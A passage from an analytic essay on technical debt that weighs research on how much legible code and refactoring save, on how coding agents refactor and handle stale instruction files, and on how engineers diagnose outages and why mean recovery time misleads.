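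In this first analysis, engineers rated both quality and productivity themselves, so a good quarter could raise both ratings. It also cannot show whether quality or productivity changed first. To address both problems, a second analysis, of 3,389 engineers, measured productivity from logs of their work and tested whether it changed after satisfaction with the code did. When satisfaction doubled, the typical time an engineer spent actively coding each change fell by 10%, and the time from sending a change for review to merging it into the main codebase fell by 22%. Earlier changes in productivity did not predict changes in satisfaction, which suggests that good code speeds up work rather than the reverse.

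The evidence on timing is weaker than it sounds. The paper measures the change in satisfaction from the third quarter of 2018 to the second quarter of 2019, and the change in productivity over the same period plus one more quarter. The reverse test needs the change in productivity to end first, but by the paper's dates the change in satisfaction did, though this may be a misprint. An engineer who moved to a better-run team would also report better code and work faster for reasons other than the code.

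On the 1-to-5 satisfaction scale that Cheng and colleagues use, a 100% rise is a doubling, such as from 2 to 4, and not a move from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied", as they describe it. Their model implies that a move across the whole scale would cut coding time by about 15%. Engineers who became more satisfied did not submit more changes or more lines of code, but they may have spent the time they saved on other work, or on larger problems that the counts don't capture. This is still the best evidence here that better code saves time, because the study compares engineers with themselves and measures their work directly.

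### How large a saving to assume

Taken at face value, *Code Red* implies that turning an alert file into a healthy one would cut the time per issue by 55%. That is probably an upper limit, since it includes the effects of file size, difficult tasks and slow companies. The fully adjusted results of Sjøberg and colleagues imply a saving of about zero, which is probably too low. Google's figure of 10 to 15% lies between them, but it reflects a larger change in how engineers felt about their code than a single clean-up is likely to bring about.

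Experiments on reading code point to a similar range. Schankin and colleagues, whom Cheng and colleagues cite, found that descriptive names helped people find errors 14% faster. Tornhill and Borg cite a study by Politowski and colleagues in which code with a smell called Spaghetti Code took 39.5% longer to understand, so removing the smell would cut reading time by 28%. In the maintenance projects that Xia and colleagues logged, reading inside the programming environment took 29% of the time, so the overall saving would be about 8%. The saving may be even smaller, because an earlier experiment by Abbes and colleagues, which Soh and colleagues describe, found no effect from Spaghetti Code unless the program also contained a God Class.

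Fewer defects would add less to the savings than the 15-fold difference suggests. Healthy files are so numerous that they account for about 62% of the defects in the *Code Red* data, while alert files account for only 12%. Bringing every warning and alert file down to the healthy average would cut total defects by 30%. Glass estimates that fixing errors takes 17% of maintenance spending, so the cut would save about 5% of the maintenance budget. A project that spends 39% of its effort on bugs would save about 12% of its effort. These estimates take the *Code Red* averages at face value and leave out the harm that defects do to users.

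A cautious reader could therefore assume that better structure saves about 10% of the time people spend changing the code, and check whether 5% or 25% would change the decision. The higher figure is more plausible for badly tangled files that people change often. This range is a judgment, not a measured result, and it describes work done largely without coding agents.

The yearly saving s is this percentage multiplied by the time people spend changing the code each year. The table shows how much yearly work the code must attract for a 20-day clean-up to break even, at the 10% discount rate and the two chances of scrapping from the billing example:

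| Time saved | Yearly work needed if p = 10% | Yearly work needed if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 days | 229 days |
| 10% | 44 days | 114 days |
| 25% | 18 days | 46 days |
| 55% (*Code Red* at face value) | 8 days | 21 days |

The billing example assumed a saving of 5 days a year. If the clean-up cuts the time spent on changes by 10%, saving 5 days requires 50 days a year of work on the code it covers, or roughly a quarter of one developer's working time. The busiest parts of a commercial system can easily need that much work, but most files do not.

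## Measuring the interest on technical debt

The yearly saving from a clean-up is the interest it removes, so measuring interest directly would settle much of the argument. But that would require knowing how long the same changes would have taken in a debt-free version of the system, which doesn't exist. Arvanitou, Argyriadou and colleagues, in *Quantifying TD Interest*, add that engineers struggle even to describe such a version, and that future interest depends on changes nobody has requested yet. Ampatzoglou, Ampatzoglou and colleagues point out in *Establishing a Framework for Managing Interest in Technical Debt* that if those changes are never requested, the team never incurs the interest.

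Arvanitou and colleagues searched the literature for formulas that express interest or maintenance cost in money or effort. From more than 1,000 articles, they found six that gave a formula for interest.

### Formulas that assume a clean version

One of the six is a model that Nugroho, Visser and Kuipers published in 2011. Its inputs are the effort of rebuilding the system from scratch (estimated from its size and programming language), the share of its lines that change each year, and a quality rating from one to five stars. Yearly maintenance effort is then

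effort = share changed × rebuilding effort / quality factor

quality factor = 2^((stars − 3) / 2)

The interest is the effort at the current rating minus the effort at five stars. Suppose that rebuilding a system would take 100 person-months and that 15% of its lines change each year:

| Stars | Quality factor | Maintenance (person-months a year) | Interest (person-months a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
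| 1 | 0.50 | 30.0 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 21.2 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 10.6 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 7.5 | 0 |

Raising the system from two stars to four would save 10.6 person-months a year, which is the s of the lifetime calculation.

The weak point is the quality factor, which is based on the assumption that each extra star cuts maintenance effort by 29%. That effect is what needs measuring. If a star cut effort by only 10%, and a three-star system still took 15 person-months, the interest at two stars would be 4.5 person-months instead of 13.7. Some evidence supports the direction of the effect. In *Faster Defect Resolution with Higher Technical Quality of Software*, Luijten and Visser (2010) tested the quality ratings of the Software Improvement Group, the consultancy where both worked, and found that all but one of the metrics in the rating model correlated with faster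 repair of defects. This correlation doesn't show that two extra stars halve the work. The interest calculation also treats all lines alike, so its result is the same whether the year's changes fall in the system's worst files or its best.

Falessi and Reichel, whose method Arvanitou and colleagues also describe, use real code as the clean version. They take the number of defects per line changed in classes that break coding rules and subtract the number expected from classes that break none. This replaces an assumption with data, but the clean classes may have fewer defects because their tasks are easier, which is also a problem for the *Code Red* comparison. The result is a number of extra defects, which a team still has to convert into days.

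### What developers report

Researchers can also ask developers how much time they lose. *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt* (Besker, Martini and Bosch, 2019) surveyed 43 developers at six companies twice a week for seven weeks. Each time, the developers estimated what share of their working time since the last survey they had wasted because of technical debt. The average over 473 reports was 23%.

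The median developer lost only 17% of their time, and the largest group lost less than 10%. Six developers lost more than half their time, so they account for roughly 30% or more of the total loss. When the researchers repeated the study with 47 developers at a German company, the average loss was 28.5%, but this covered only each developer's main task that week.

*The Pricey Bill of Technical Debt* (2017), an earlier survey by the same researchers, reported a higher figure, 36%. It asked 258 practitioners in several roles for a single overall estimate. People can probably recall the last few days more accurately than they can estimate across all their work, so 23% is the more trustworthy number, although the two surveys also asked different people.

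The best-known figure, 42% of developers' time, comes from *The Developer Coefficient*, a survey sponsored by the payments company Stripe. It asked developers to guess how many hours a week the average developer at their company spent "addressing" technical debt. That can include removing the debt, which is principal rather than interest. ADTmag's *Study Says Enterprise Misuse of Developers Costs Billions* (2018) reports that the survey's "lost productivity" came from tasks such as debugging and code maintenance, but clean systems need those too. Tornhill and Borg repeat the 42% as time wasted on debt, but it is too broad to measure interest.

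The 23% figure has a milder form of the same problem. Developers counted extra refactoring as wasted time, but some of that work reduces the debt itself, so it isn't interest. They also counted debt in tests, requirements and infrastructure, much of which clearer code would not remove. Every answer relied on the developer's guess at how long the work would have taken without the debt. For an average team, 23% is therefore better treated as an upper limit on what legible code could save than as an estimate. The cautious assumption of 10% is compatible with that limit.

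The ceiling may be much higher for a particular team, since average losses at individual companies in the study ranged from 18% to 52%. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams that mix people and AI, sets the slowdown at maximum debt to 23%. Because 23% was the average loss, the simulation probably understates how much a badly indebted system slows its developers.

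The reports also offer some evidence that technical debt leads to more debt. In 24% of them, developers said that existing debt had forced them to add more, though in over half of those reports they chose the mildest answer, "to a very little extent".

### Why tool estimates measure principal

SonarQube and similar tools estimate technical debt automatically. SonarQube assigns each rule violation a repair time and reports the total as the project's technical debt. For example, it assigns an overly complex function 5 minutes plus 1 minute for each point of complexity above the limit, as *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020) describes, so a function 10 points over the limit adds 15 minutes.

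Those 15 minutes are the time needed to fix the function, so the total is an estimate of principal, not interest. The estimate is the same whether developers change the function every week or haven't opened it for ten years. A report of "200 days of technical debt" means that fixing everything would take 200 days, but the team may be losing far more time than that to the debt every year, or almost none.

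Three of the six interest formulas include principal as an input, much as a bank multiplies a loan by an interest rate. Unlike a loan, however, code has no fixed rate. Some flaws take a lot of work to remove but cause little trouble, while others waste time every day and would take a minute to correct.

The repair times are also doubtful as estimates of principal. Arvanitou and colleagues conclude that estimates of principal are not much more accurate than estimates of interest, citing a 2020 study by Baldassarre, Lenarduzzi and colleagues of the accuracy of SonarQube's repair times. Tools also agree poorly with each other. According to *An Overview and Comparison of Technical Debt Measurement Tools*, each tool has its own rules and definitions, and many give no figure in money or effort at all. A team can use such a tool to find violations and see whether they are increasing, but should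 not use the total as s in the lifetime calculation. Even as an estimate of L, the total needs checking against a few real repairs.

### Google's search for a metric

Metrics might still be useful if they predicted where engineers lose time. *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt* (Jaspan and Green, 2023) describes Google's attempt to find such metrics. Google's quarterly survey asks engineers which of ten kinds of technical debt have hindered their work. The researchers chose three kinds: code that had degraded over time, teams that lacked the necessary expertise, and migrations (moves to a newer technology) that were needed or under way. They tested whether 117 metrics predicted the engineers' answers. The metrics used data such as the number of "TODO" notes in the code and the share of code whose authors had left the team.

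No single metric predicted the engineers' answers, and the linear models explained less than 1% of the variation in them. A more flexible model that combined all the metrics did somewhat better. When it flagged a problem, it was right more than 80% of the time, but it found only 10 to 25% of the problems that engineers reported.

Jaspan and Green suggest that some kinds of debt may have no such metric, because engineers judge code against what it could be. Their example is a program written in Python 2, an old version of the language, which carries no debt of this kind while Python 2 meets everyone's needs. Once the company prefers Python 3, the whole program needs migrating, even though its code hasn't changed.

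The result does not rule out better metrics. The researchers tried only data that Google already had, and the three kinds of technical debt they tested did not include poor code quality, which is a separate category in the survey. The survey answers that the metrics were meant to predict are also noisy, since a team of 100 engineers typically returns nine or ten responses a quarter.

Google still uses the survey to track debt over time. After the company introduced training, tools and a framework for managing debt, the share of engineers who felt at least moderately hindered by debt or overly complicated code fell substantially. Jaspan and Green credit this effort, but they had no comparison group, and the survey does not measure how many hours engineers lost.

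### Interest depends on how often code changes

For a single file, the interest is roughly

yearly interest = changes a year × extra time per change

The number of changes therefore matters as much as the state of the code. Suppose a company has three untidy files:

| File | Changes a year | Extra time per change | Yearly interest | Time to clean up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 60 | 1 hour | 60 hours | 40 hours |
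| Tax reports | 2 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 80 hours |
| Import from a retired system | 0 | 10 hours | 0 hours | 100 hours |

The invoice file is the tidiest of the three but accounts for 79% of the interest. Cleaning it up takes eight months to save as much work as it required, compared with five years for the tax reports. A tool that ranked the files by repair time would reverse the order in which they should be cleaned up.

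Some methods account for how much code changes. One of the six formulas, by Martini and colleagues, scores each file for complexity and likely bugs, then multiplies the score by the amount of code changed. Borg and colleagues likewise advise companies to be especially careful to keep code smells out of files that change often.

A team can get the number of changes from its version-control system, but past changes are an imperfect guide to future ones. Debt can also lower the count, because developers may avoid a confusing file and write workarounds elsewhere, so that its interest shows up in other files. Developers told Besker and colleagues that workarounds were among their extra activities. It is therefore worth asking the team why a file never changes before leaving it alone.

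### Interest paid by coding agents

Coding agents make interest easier to observe because their logs record every step and the provider bills for every token, the small unit of text that a model processes. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) found that agents reviewing and fixing code used 3.5 to 6.1% fewer tokens for each additional point of Code Health, but the link disappeared when the researchers adjusted for file size.

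That study still compares different files. With agents, researchers can compare a system with a clean version of itself, at least for small debts, because an agent, unlike a developer, can repeat a task without remembering the first attempt. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. Instruction files tell agents how to work on a project, and agents load them at the start of every session. They chose three real projects whose instruction files each contained an outdated line: a command for running tests, the location of a piece of code, and a procedure for adding a component. Two AI models fixed 22 planted bugs with the line left outdated, corrected or deleted, in 732 runs.

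The outdated test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed. With it, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically needed 7.8 tool calls (single actions such as a search or an edit) to finish a task, compared with 5.8 with the corrected command. In 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. Deleting the command did not reduce the number of calls, because the agent then had to work out how to run the tests. The evidence for the two extra calls is tentative, because the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the runs of the other model, Claude Haiku 5.5, varied too much to show any effect.

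The outdated code location had no measurable effect. None of the tasks needed that code, and no agent followed the line in 84 runs. In this respect, the line resembles the import file that nobody changes. Mehtiyev and colleagues measured the effect of one encounter with an outdated line, but not how often everyday tasks lead to such lines. If a project's agents ran the outdated test command in 1,000 sessions a year, with two extra calls each time, they would make 2,000 extra calls, while correcting the command would take a single edit.

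The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run whichever version of the line they had, so a team that looked only at results would not notice the interest. Only 21 of the 133 runs that followed an outdated line ended with a report that mentioned the mismatch, and none of those reports recommended correcting the file. No agent corrected it in any of the 732 runs, although nobody had asked them to. Until someone corrects it, every later session that needs the line is likely to repeat the same extra work.

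## Whether cleaning up code later reduces defects and effort

Writing quick code first and refactoring it once the product succeeds makes sense only if refactoring makes a tangled system easier to change. *Code Red* finds a gap between healthy and tangled files, but this doesn't show whether refactoring helps, because many of the healthy files may never have been tangled.

### One refactoring, step by step

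Suppose the billing program has a function that emails customers who haven't paid:

```python
def send_reminder(invoice, customer, today):
    days = (today - invoice.date).days
    if days > 30:                          # late payers lose their discount
        invoice.total += invoice.discount
        invoice.discount = 0
    fee = 0
    if days > 30 and customer.type != CHARITY:
        periods = (days - 31) // 30 + 1
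        fee = min(invoice.total * 0.015 * periods, invoice.total * 0.1)
    email(customer, f"Please pay {invoice.total + fee}")
```

A common refactoring called Extract Method moves a block of code into a function of its own. Here the four lines that work out the fee can give way to a call to the longer of the two late-fee functions:

```python
    fee = late_fee(invoice.total, days, customer.type)
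```

Someone who rewords the email no longer has to read the fee rules. A test can check the fee without sending an email. The company's website can call the same function instead of containing its own copy of the rules, so a new fee cap needs only one edit.

But if the programmer puts the new line above the lines that cancel the discount, the program charges the fee on the discounted total. On a $1,000 invoice with a $50 discount, a customer who is ten days late then pays a fee of $14.25 instead of $15. The program shows no error message, and tests of `late_fee` alone still pass.

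Bavota, De Carluccio and colleagues describe a real mistake of this kind in *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?* (2012). A developer of ArgoUML, a program for drawing software diagrams, swapped two instructions while extracting a function. Afterwards the program still added each new diagram to its list but no longer selected it.

### The Windows 7 clean-up

The best evidence that late refactoring works comes from Microsoft. In *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits*, Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan (2012) examined a team that spent several years reducing dependencies between Windows binaries, the separate program files that make up the system. Because of these dependencies, two groups working on unrelated features could break each other's work. The team gave each binary a layer number, split or replaced binaries that broke the layering, and set up an automatic check that blocked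 new violations.

The researchers compared Windows 7 with its predecessor, Vista. Dependencies grew overall, but more slowly where the team had refactored most. The total held steady or fell only among the most refactored 12% of binaries. Binaries in the most refactored quarter gained 39% as many new neighbors (other binaries linked by a dependency) as the average modified binary, compared with 72% for the quarter with the most changes of any kind.

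Most binaries also had fewer defects in the six months after release than in Vista, and the drop was about 12% larger in the most refactored quarter of binaries. The team had not concentrated on binaries with many defects, so the larger drop is probably not just the worst binaries returning towards the average. Still, Kim and colleagues stress that they found only a correlation. More expert developers or easier features could explain it, and the automatic check may have contributed. The study didn't measure whether developers worked faster afterwards.

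A later version of the study, *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits at Microsoft* (2014), compares the 5% of modules that the team favored most for refactoring with the other 95%. Dependencies and several measures of complexity fell more in the favored modules, but those modules also grew more in size. Long files take longer to work on, so the growth may offset some of the benefit.

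For the 2012 study, the researchers also surveyed 328 Microsoft engineers who had mentioned refactoring in their change comments. Of these engineers, 43% said they had seen better readability and 27% said they had seen fewer bugs. However, 77% named new bugs and regressions (things that used to work and no longer do) as a risk, and 24% named extra testing. One engineer asked how to measure the value of preventing a bug.

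The engineers estimated that they spent about 13 hours a month on refactoring, or 8% of a 160-hour month. If refactoring produced the whole 10% saving assumed earlier for well-structured code, it would save roughly the time it took, and little more. The comparison is rough because the survey covered only people who refactor and the 10% applies only to time spent changing code.

### Refactorings that bring bugs

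Bavota and colleagues give less reason for confidence. They identified 12,922 refactorings in the release histories of three open-source Java projects, then traced bug fixes back to the changes that had last touched the faulty lines. About 15% of the refactored classes had received a bug-inducing change in the same release. The share varied by kind of refactoring:

| Refactoring | What it does | Classes refactored | Share with a bug-inducing change |
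|---|---|---|---|
| Extract Interface | Lists a class's operations separately from its code | 128 | 4% |
| Rename Method | Gives a function a new name | 1,158 | 15% |
| Extract Method | Moves a block into its own function | 374 | 21% |
| Pull Up Method | Moves a function into a more general class | 15 | 40% |

The paper concludes that refactored classes were in general no more likely than others to receive a bug-inducing change. This reading is generous to refactoring, because most releases had no recorded bug-inducing changes and so could not show a difference. In about half of the 22 releases that had some, refactored classes were significantly more likely to receive one, and in no release were they significantly less likely.

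This doesn't prove that the refactorings caused the bugs. The method matches a refactoring and a bug-inducing change if both affected the same class between two releases, even if they were separate pieces of work. It also doesn't count bugs that refactoring prevented.

### Why the studies disagree

Much depends on what a study counts. Kim, Cai and Kim (2011) examined three large open-source projects before and after refactorings of their interfaces, the parts of a program that other code calls. The number of bug fixes rose after these refactorings, but each fix took less time. A study that counted only fixes would have called the refactoring harmful, and one that timed them would have called it a success. In the lifetime calculation both belong in s: if fixes rise by 20% and each takes 30% less time, total repair time falls by 16%. (These percentages are only an illustration.)

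Developers also choose what to refactor. In the Microsoft survey, 57% of the answers about when people refactor mentioned a change they needed to make soon, and 46% of developers said they refactored while fixing bugs or adding features. Refactored code is therefore often about to change a lot, and researchers can easily attribute bugs from a new feature to the refactoring. The Windows study largely avoids this problem because the team kept its refactoring in separate branches (parallel copies of the code).

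The scale of a clean-up may also matter. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on human developers as mixed. Cedrim and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of refactorings removed code smells and more than 30% introduced new ones, while Szoke and colleagues found measurable improvement only from large, systematic clean-ups. This fits the Windows result. There is little evidence that small, scattered edits can repair a badly tangled system.

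Studies with short follow-up make refactoring look worse than it is, because new bugs tend to appear soon after a change while the savings build up over years. The 20-day clean-up of the billing program, which saves 5 days a year, would look like a net loss of time in any study shorter than four years.

### What coding agents do when they refactor

Agents make late clean-up much easier to attempt. Horikawa and colleagues found 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits that agents made to open-source Java projects, and in 26.1% of the commits the agent explicitly set out to refactor. In those commits, the median change in the number of code smells was zero, though the average fell because a few commits removed many smells. Refactorings such as Extract Method shortened the affected class by a median of 15 lines, but the researchers didn't check how much of that code had moved to another class.

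About 89% of the commits came from one agent, OpenAI Codex, in versions that are now old. Smell counts also don't measure every part of legibility. The agents' most common refactoring was renaming a variable, which doesn't change smell counts, just as better names would not change the structural scores of the late-fee functions. The zero result therefore shows that agents rarely repaired structure, but the code may still have become easier to read.

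Other studies of agents' work in 2026 found a similar pattern. In *How do Agents Refactor*, Ottenhof, Penner and colleagues (2026) report that the five most common agent refactorings all changed annotations, which are labels attached to code, while human developers made more varied structural changes. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability* (2026) found that the Maintainability Index, a structural score, fell in 56.1% of commits in which agents tried to improve readability. *SmellBench* (2026) planted smells in clean code from real projects, and the best pairing of agent and model scored only 50.34 for removing them, partly because the agents missed problems that spanned several files. That pairing used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, so current agents may do better.

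Agents can make deeper changes if a tool tells them where to look. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, had an agent refactor 24,620 short programs twice, once on its own judgment and once with CodeScene's reports of code smells. They counted a refactoring as effective if the program still passed its tests and its Code Health score rose:

| Language | Effective without reports | Effective with reports |
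|---|---|---|
| C++ | 17.6% | 42.8% |
| Java | 33.6% | 54.8% |
| Python | 34.4% | 60.3% |

With the reports, Extract Method rose from 6% to 45% of the agent's Java refactorings. But the agent often split a long function into pieces that passed long lists of values to one another. The number of Java functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825, so some of the complexity had moved from inside the functions to the connections between them. The agent also used three to five times as many tokens with the reports.

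These results come from a small open model working on competition programs, without access to the tests. The experiment used the same score to guide the agent and to evaluate it, and one of the researchers works at CodeScene. The experiment is better evidence that an agent can follow a code-smell report than that the resulting code is cheaper to maintain.

*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers accepted 73.5% of 438 refactorings proposed by AI agents, including some that introduced new quality or security problems. Developers' approval therefore doesn't show that a refactoring improved the code.

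### Paying early or paying late

Waiting makes sense when a team will soon learn whether its program has a future. Suppose a new program has a 50% chance of being scrapped in its first year and, if it survives, a 10% chance in each later year. Cleaning it up now costs L days. If the team waits and the program is scrapped, it pays nothing. If the program survives, the team has missed the first year's saving, s, and has to pay for the clean-up at k times the original cost. The expected cost of waiting is

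q × (s + k × L)

With a 10% discount rate, q is 0.5 / 1.1, or about 0.45. The team should clean up now if L is less than this cost (assuming that a later clean-up would still be worthwhile). If waiting doesn't make the clean-up harder, k is 1, and the three cases from the billing example come out as follows:

| | Cost of cleaning up now (days) | Expected cost of waiting a year (days) |
|---|---|---|
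| Without AI: L = 20, s = 5 | 20 | 11.4 |
| AI cuts L to a tenth and s to a half | 2 | 2.0 |
| AI cuts both to a tenth | 2 | 1.1 |

Without AI, waiting saves almost nine days. With fast AI refactoring, it saves a day at most, because a team that cleans up a program that is later scrapped wastes only two days. In the middle case the choice is almost even, and if waiting doubles the clean-up time, it loses the team 3.0 days, so the team should clean up now. Faster refactoring therefore strengthens the overall case for legibility but makes its timing less important.

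One practitioner quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) used to set aside whole days for cleaning up code and now does it "much more ad-hoc". Agents may need prompting to clean up code. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) found some refactoring in 36.7% of the patches people wrote to resolve reported issues, but in only 21.4% of those agents wrote.

How fast k grows depends on what has to be cleaned up. Long functions may not get much worse with age, since *How do Java methods grow* (2015) found that systems grow mainly by gaining new functions rather than by changing existing ones. But the new functions may come to depend on the old ones, and agents do worse on code that is already badly tangled. In the experiment by Hagatulah and colleagues, structural changes broke such programs more often.

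Knowledge about the code is harder to add later. An agent can extract the fee calculation from `send_reminder` years after someone wrote it, because everything it needs is in the code. But a reader can't tell from the short late-fee function that customer type 2 means a charity or that the cap comes from the company's contracts. The author can write that down in a few minutes while they still remember it. Years later, someone may have to search old contracts or ask people who have left.

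Tests are also worth writing early. Engineers told Kim and colleagues that without good tests they had no safety net for refactoring, and one said the main risk was misunderstanding corner cases in the original code. An agent can write tests later, but if it derives them from the code alone, they will record what the program does, including its mistakes. A team unsure of its product's future can therefore put off fixing long functions and awkward structure if, from the start, it records the reasons for its rules and tests the results that matter to customers.

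## How engineers diagnose outages, and what understanding saves

The savings estimated so far come from planned changes, where an hour saved is worth an hour of a developer's time. An hour saved during an outage can be worth far more, because customers can't use the service until someone restores it. People who understand a system should find its faults sooner. If clear code helps them understand it, the yearly saving, s, should also include the value of shorter outages.

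### An outage step by step

Suppose the company with the billing program has a website that shows customers their invoices and calculates any late fee each time they open one. At 9:00 on Monday, an alert shows that a fifth of invoice pages are failing, but not why. The engineer on call guesses that the morning's software release broke the pages and undoes the release. Ten minutes later the pages are still failing, so the release was not the cause.

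The engineer's next step depends on their mental model. One who knows that the page calculates the fee on the spot will suspect the invoices, since the same code works for the other four-fifths. The engineer compares the invoices and quickly finds that all the failing ones came from a business the company has just bought, and that none of them has a date. Without a date, the code can't count the days that have passed. At 9:25 the engineer applies a temporary fix that shows these invoices without a fee. The repair takes longer, because colleagues have to fill in the dates and change the import program so that it rejects undated invoices.

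Another engineer might wrongly believe that the nightly reminder program stores the fees that the website displays. This engineer reads the program's log, finds nothing wrong and runs the program again to be safe. By 9:50 the pages are still failing. The engineer's mistake has doubled the length of the outage and sent thousands of customers a second reminder.

*Winter storm STELLA*, SNAFUcatchers' 2017 report on how engineers handle failures, describes a similar cycle in real responses. After an alert, engineers search for the cause, form a provisional explanation, and use it to guide further searching. Each attempted fix also tests the explanation.

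### Why mental models are partial and out of date

The researchers Richard Cook and David Woods and the engineer John Allspaw offer an explanation of why even experts hold wrong models. Nobody can see running software directly. Engineers see graphs, logs and the output of commands, and infer the rest. Each person's picture covers only part of the system, and it goes out of date as colleagues make changes. Woods' theorem, as the report calls it, holds that the accuracy of any one person's model falls rapidly as a system grows more complex. (Despite the name, it is a generalization from experience and not a mathematical result.)

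The STELLA report came out of a workshop of about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University. Each company presented one failure that its staff had contained, and the others questioned them about it. All three failures involved a wrong or incomplete model:

- An engineer set up a single test server, believing that this couldn't affect any others. The change made several hundred servers start installing an incompatible version of their web server program, which then failed to start. A few servers kept the site running only because their own update process was broken.
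- A service for building and testing software stopped responding, and restarting its machines helped only briefly. The team came to suspect a message server run by an outside provider, although its console showed it as healthy and the provider said it was not at fault. Moving to a new message server solved the problem.
- A system took so long to start that even simple commands needed minutes. Staff examined the main server and the network and switched to a backup. The cause was a stalled log-processing program further down the line, a possibility they considered only late in the search.

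In each case the trouble came from an unexpected interaction between components. SNAFUcatchers call this hidden weakness "dark debt". Engineers can see technical debt in the code and remove it by refactoring, but they can't find dark debt by examining each component separately. If most serious outages start this way, making individual files clearer will prevent few of them. But the three cases don't show that most do, because the companies chose which failures to present and may well have preferred surprising ones to ordinary bugs.

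Clear code can still help after such a failure has begun. Engineers normally use a component through its interface and ignore how it works inside. But a component in a bad state no longer behaves as its interface specifies, so somebody has to understand the inside (Surfing Complexity, *Taming complexity*, 2020). That person may not be the one who received the alert. Splitting a system among teams reduces what each engineer has to know, but incidents often cross team boundaries (Surfing Complexity, 2026).

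### How responders narrow down a cause

Allspaw (2015) studied one outage at an online marketplace in detail for a master's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*. A blog summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), identifies the marketplace as Etsy and the date as December 4, 2014, during the holiday shopping season. The homepage's personalized feed stopped working while the team responsible for it was giving a lunchtime talk about it in a conference room.

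Allspaw identified three rules of thumb that the engineers used to find the cause:

1. Look first for a recent software change that coincides with the problem.
2. If no change fits, widen the search to any cause they can imagine.
3. Choose the direction that comes most easily to mind, because the symptoms resemble a recent failure or one that was hard to diagnose in the past.

Engineers can apply the first rule with little understanding of the system, because they only need a list of recent releases. The second rule requires more understanding, because engineers can only think of causes that fit their mental models. The third rule can save time when failures repeat, but it can waste time when a new failure only looks like an old one.

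The engineers also had a rule to rely on review by colleagues more than on automated tests when making fixes. A reviewer during an outage has to judge within minutes whether a change is safe, and this may be where clear code helps most directly. The thesis can't show how much time clear code saves, because a single outage provides no comparison.

### Restoring service without understanding the fault

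Engineers have other aids that don't depend on readable code. Logs record events in order, metrics count things such as failed pages, and tracing follows one request through every service it touches. If the latest release caused the failure, rolling back to an earlier version can restore service in minutes, and the team can look for the bug afterwards.

For many outages, these aids probably save more time than clear code does. Papapanagiotou (2025), in slides for a conference on keeping services running, argues that engineers spend recovery time finding the right dashboards, logs and instructions rather than reasoning. A team with that problem should organize its tools before it works on making its code clearer. But these aids have limits. SNAFUcatchers note that companies usually set up monitoring for problems they expect, and in the slow-start case the stalled program was part of the logging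 system. A rollback can also make a failure worse, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, when engineers removed new code on a mistaken guess.

The usual quick remedies couldn't fix Microsoft's outage of November 12, 2026. Most users of Exchange Online, its email service, lost access to their mailboxes for much of a day. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a fault in the Windows software on its gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to services such as email. Under heavy load, too many tasks waited for the same lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. The servers ran out of processing power and memory and stopped responding.

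A fix for another problem had introduced the fault in July, and the faulty code had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. In November three conditions coincided. Some servers were out of service, an automatic system had moved traffic from Teams, the chat and meeting service, onto the same gateways about 15 hours earlier, and American traffic was at its daily peak. As servers failed, their users moved to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. At worst, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

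The software change that caused the fault was four months old, so looking for recent changes would not have found it, and Microsoft's normal rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse it. Engineers had to work out which code was faulty before they could write an update that returned it to its earlier behavior, which was still a kind of rollback. Restarted servers also failed again under the waiting traffic, so staff had to take them out of service in large groups to update them.

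Clearer code might have shortened the diagnosis, but it is less likely to have prevented the outage. The fault was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had run its load tests mostly on weaker ones. Someone reading the code could easily miss a problem that depends on hardware and traffic, and a test on the newer machines would have had a better chance of finding it. This account of the cause would be the same whether people or AI wrote the July change. Establishing the facts also took time. The preliminary report attributes the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, while Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version, attributes it to planned maintenance.

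### Why average recovery time is a poor measure

Companies often judge their response to outages by mean time to recovery, the total length of all outages divided by their number. This seems a natural way to test whether understanding pays. The trouble is that most outages are short and a few are very long, so the long ones dominate the average. Suppose a company has nine outages of 30 minutes and one of 24 hours in a year:

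| What changes | Outages in the year | Mean time to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nine of 30 minutes, one of 24 hours | 171 minutes |
| Engineers diagnose short outages twice as fast | Nine of 15 minutes, one of 24 hours | 158 minutes |
| By luck, no long outage happens | Ten of 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Clearer code prevents six short outages | Three of 30 minutes, one of 24 hours | 383 minutes |

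The average length of an outage can fall by more than 80% through luck, yet barely change when diagnosis improves. It can also more than double when engineers prevent short outages, even though customers lose less time in total. The median is steadier, but it doesn't reflect how long the longest outages last, and those do the most damage.

The length of an outage also depends partly on when it is considered over. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of the final report, reports that users were affected from 16:20 UTC on November 12 until 16:10 the next day. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 on November 14. The outage therefore lasted either just under 24 hours or just under 36.

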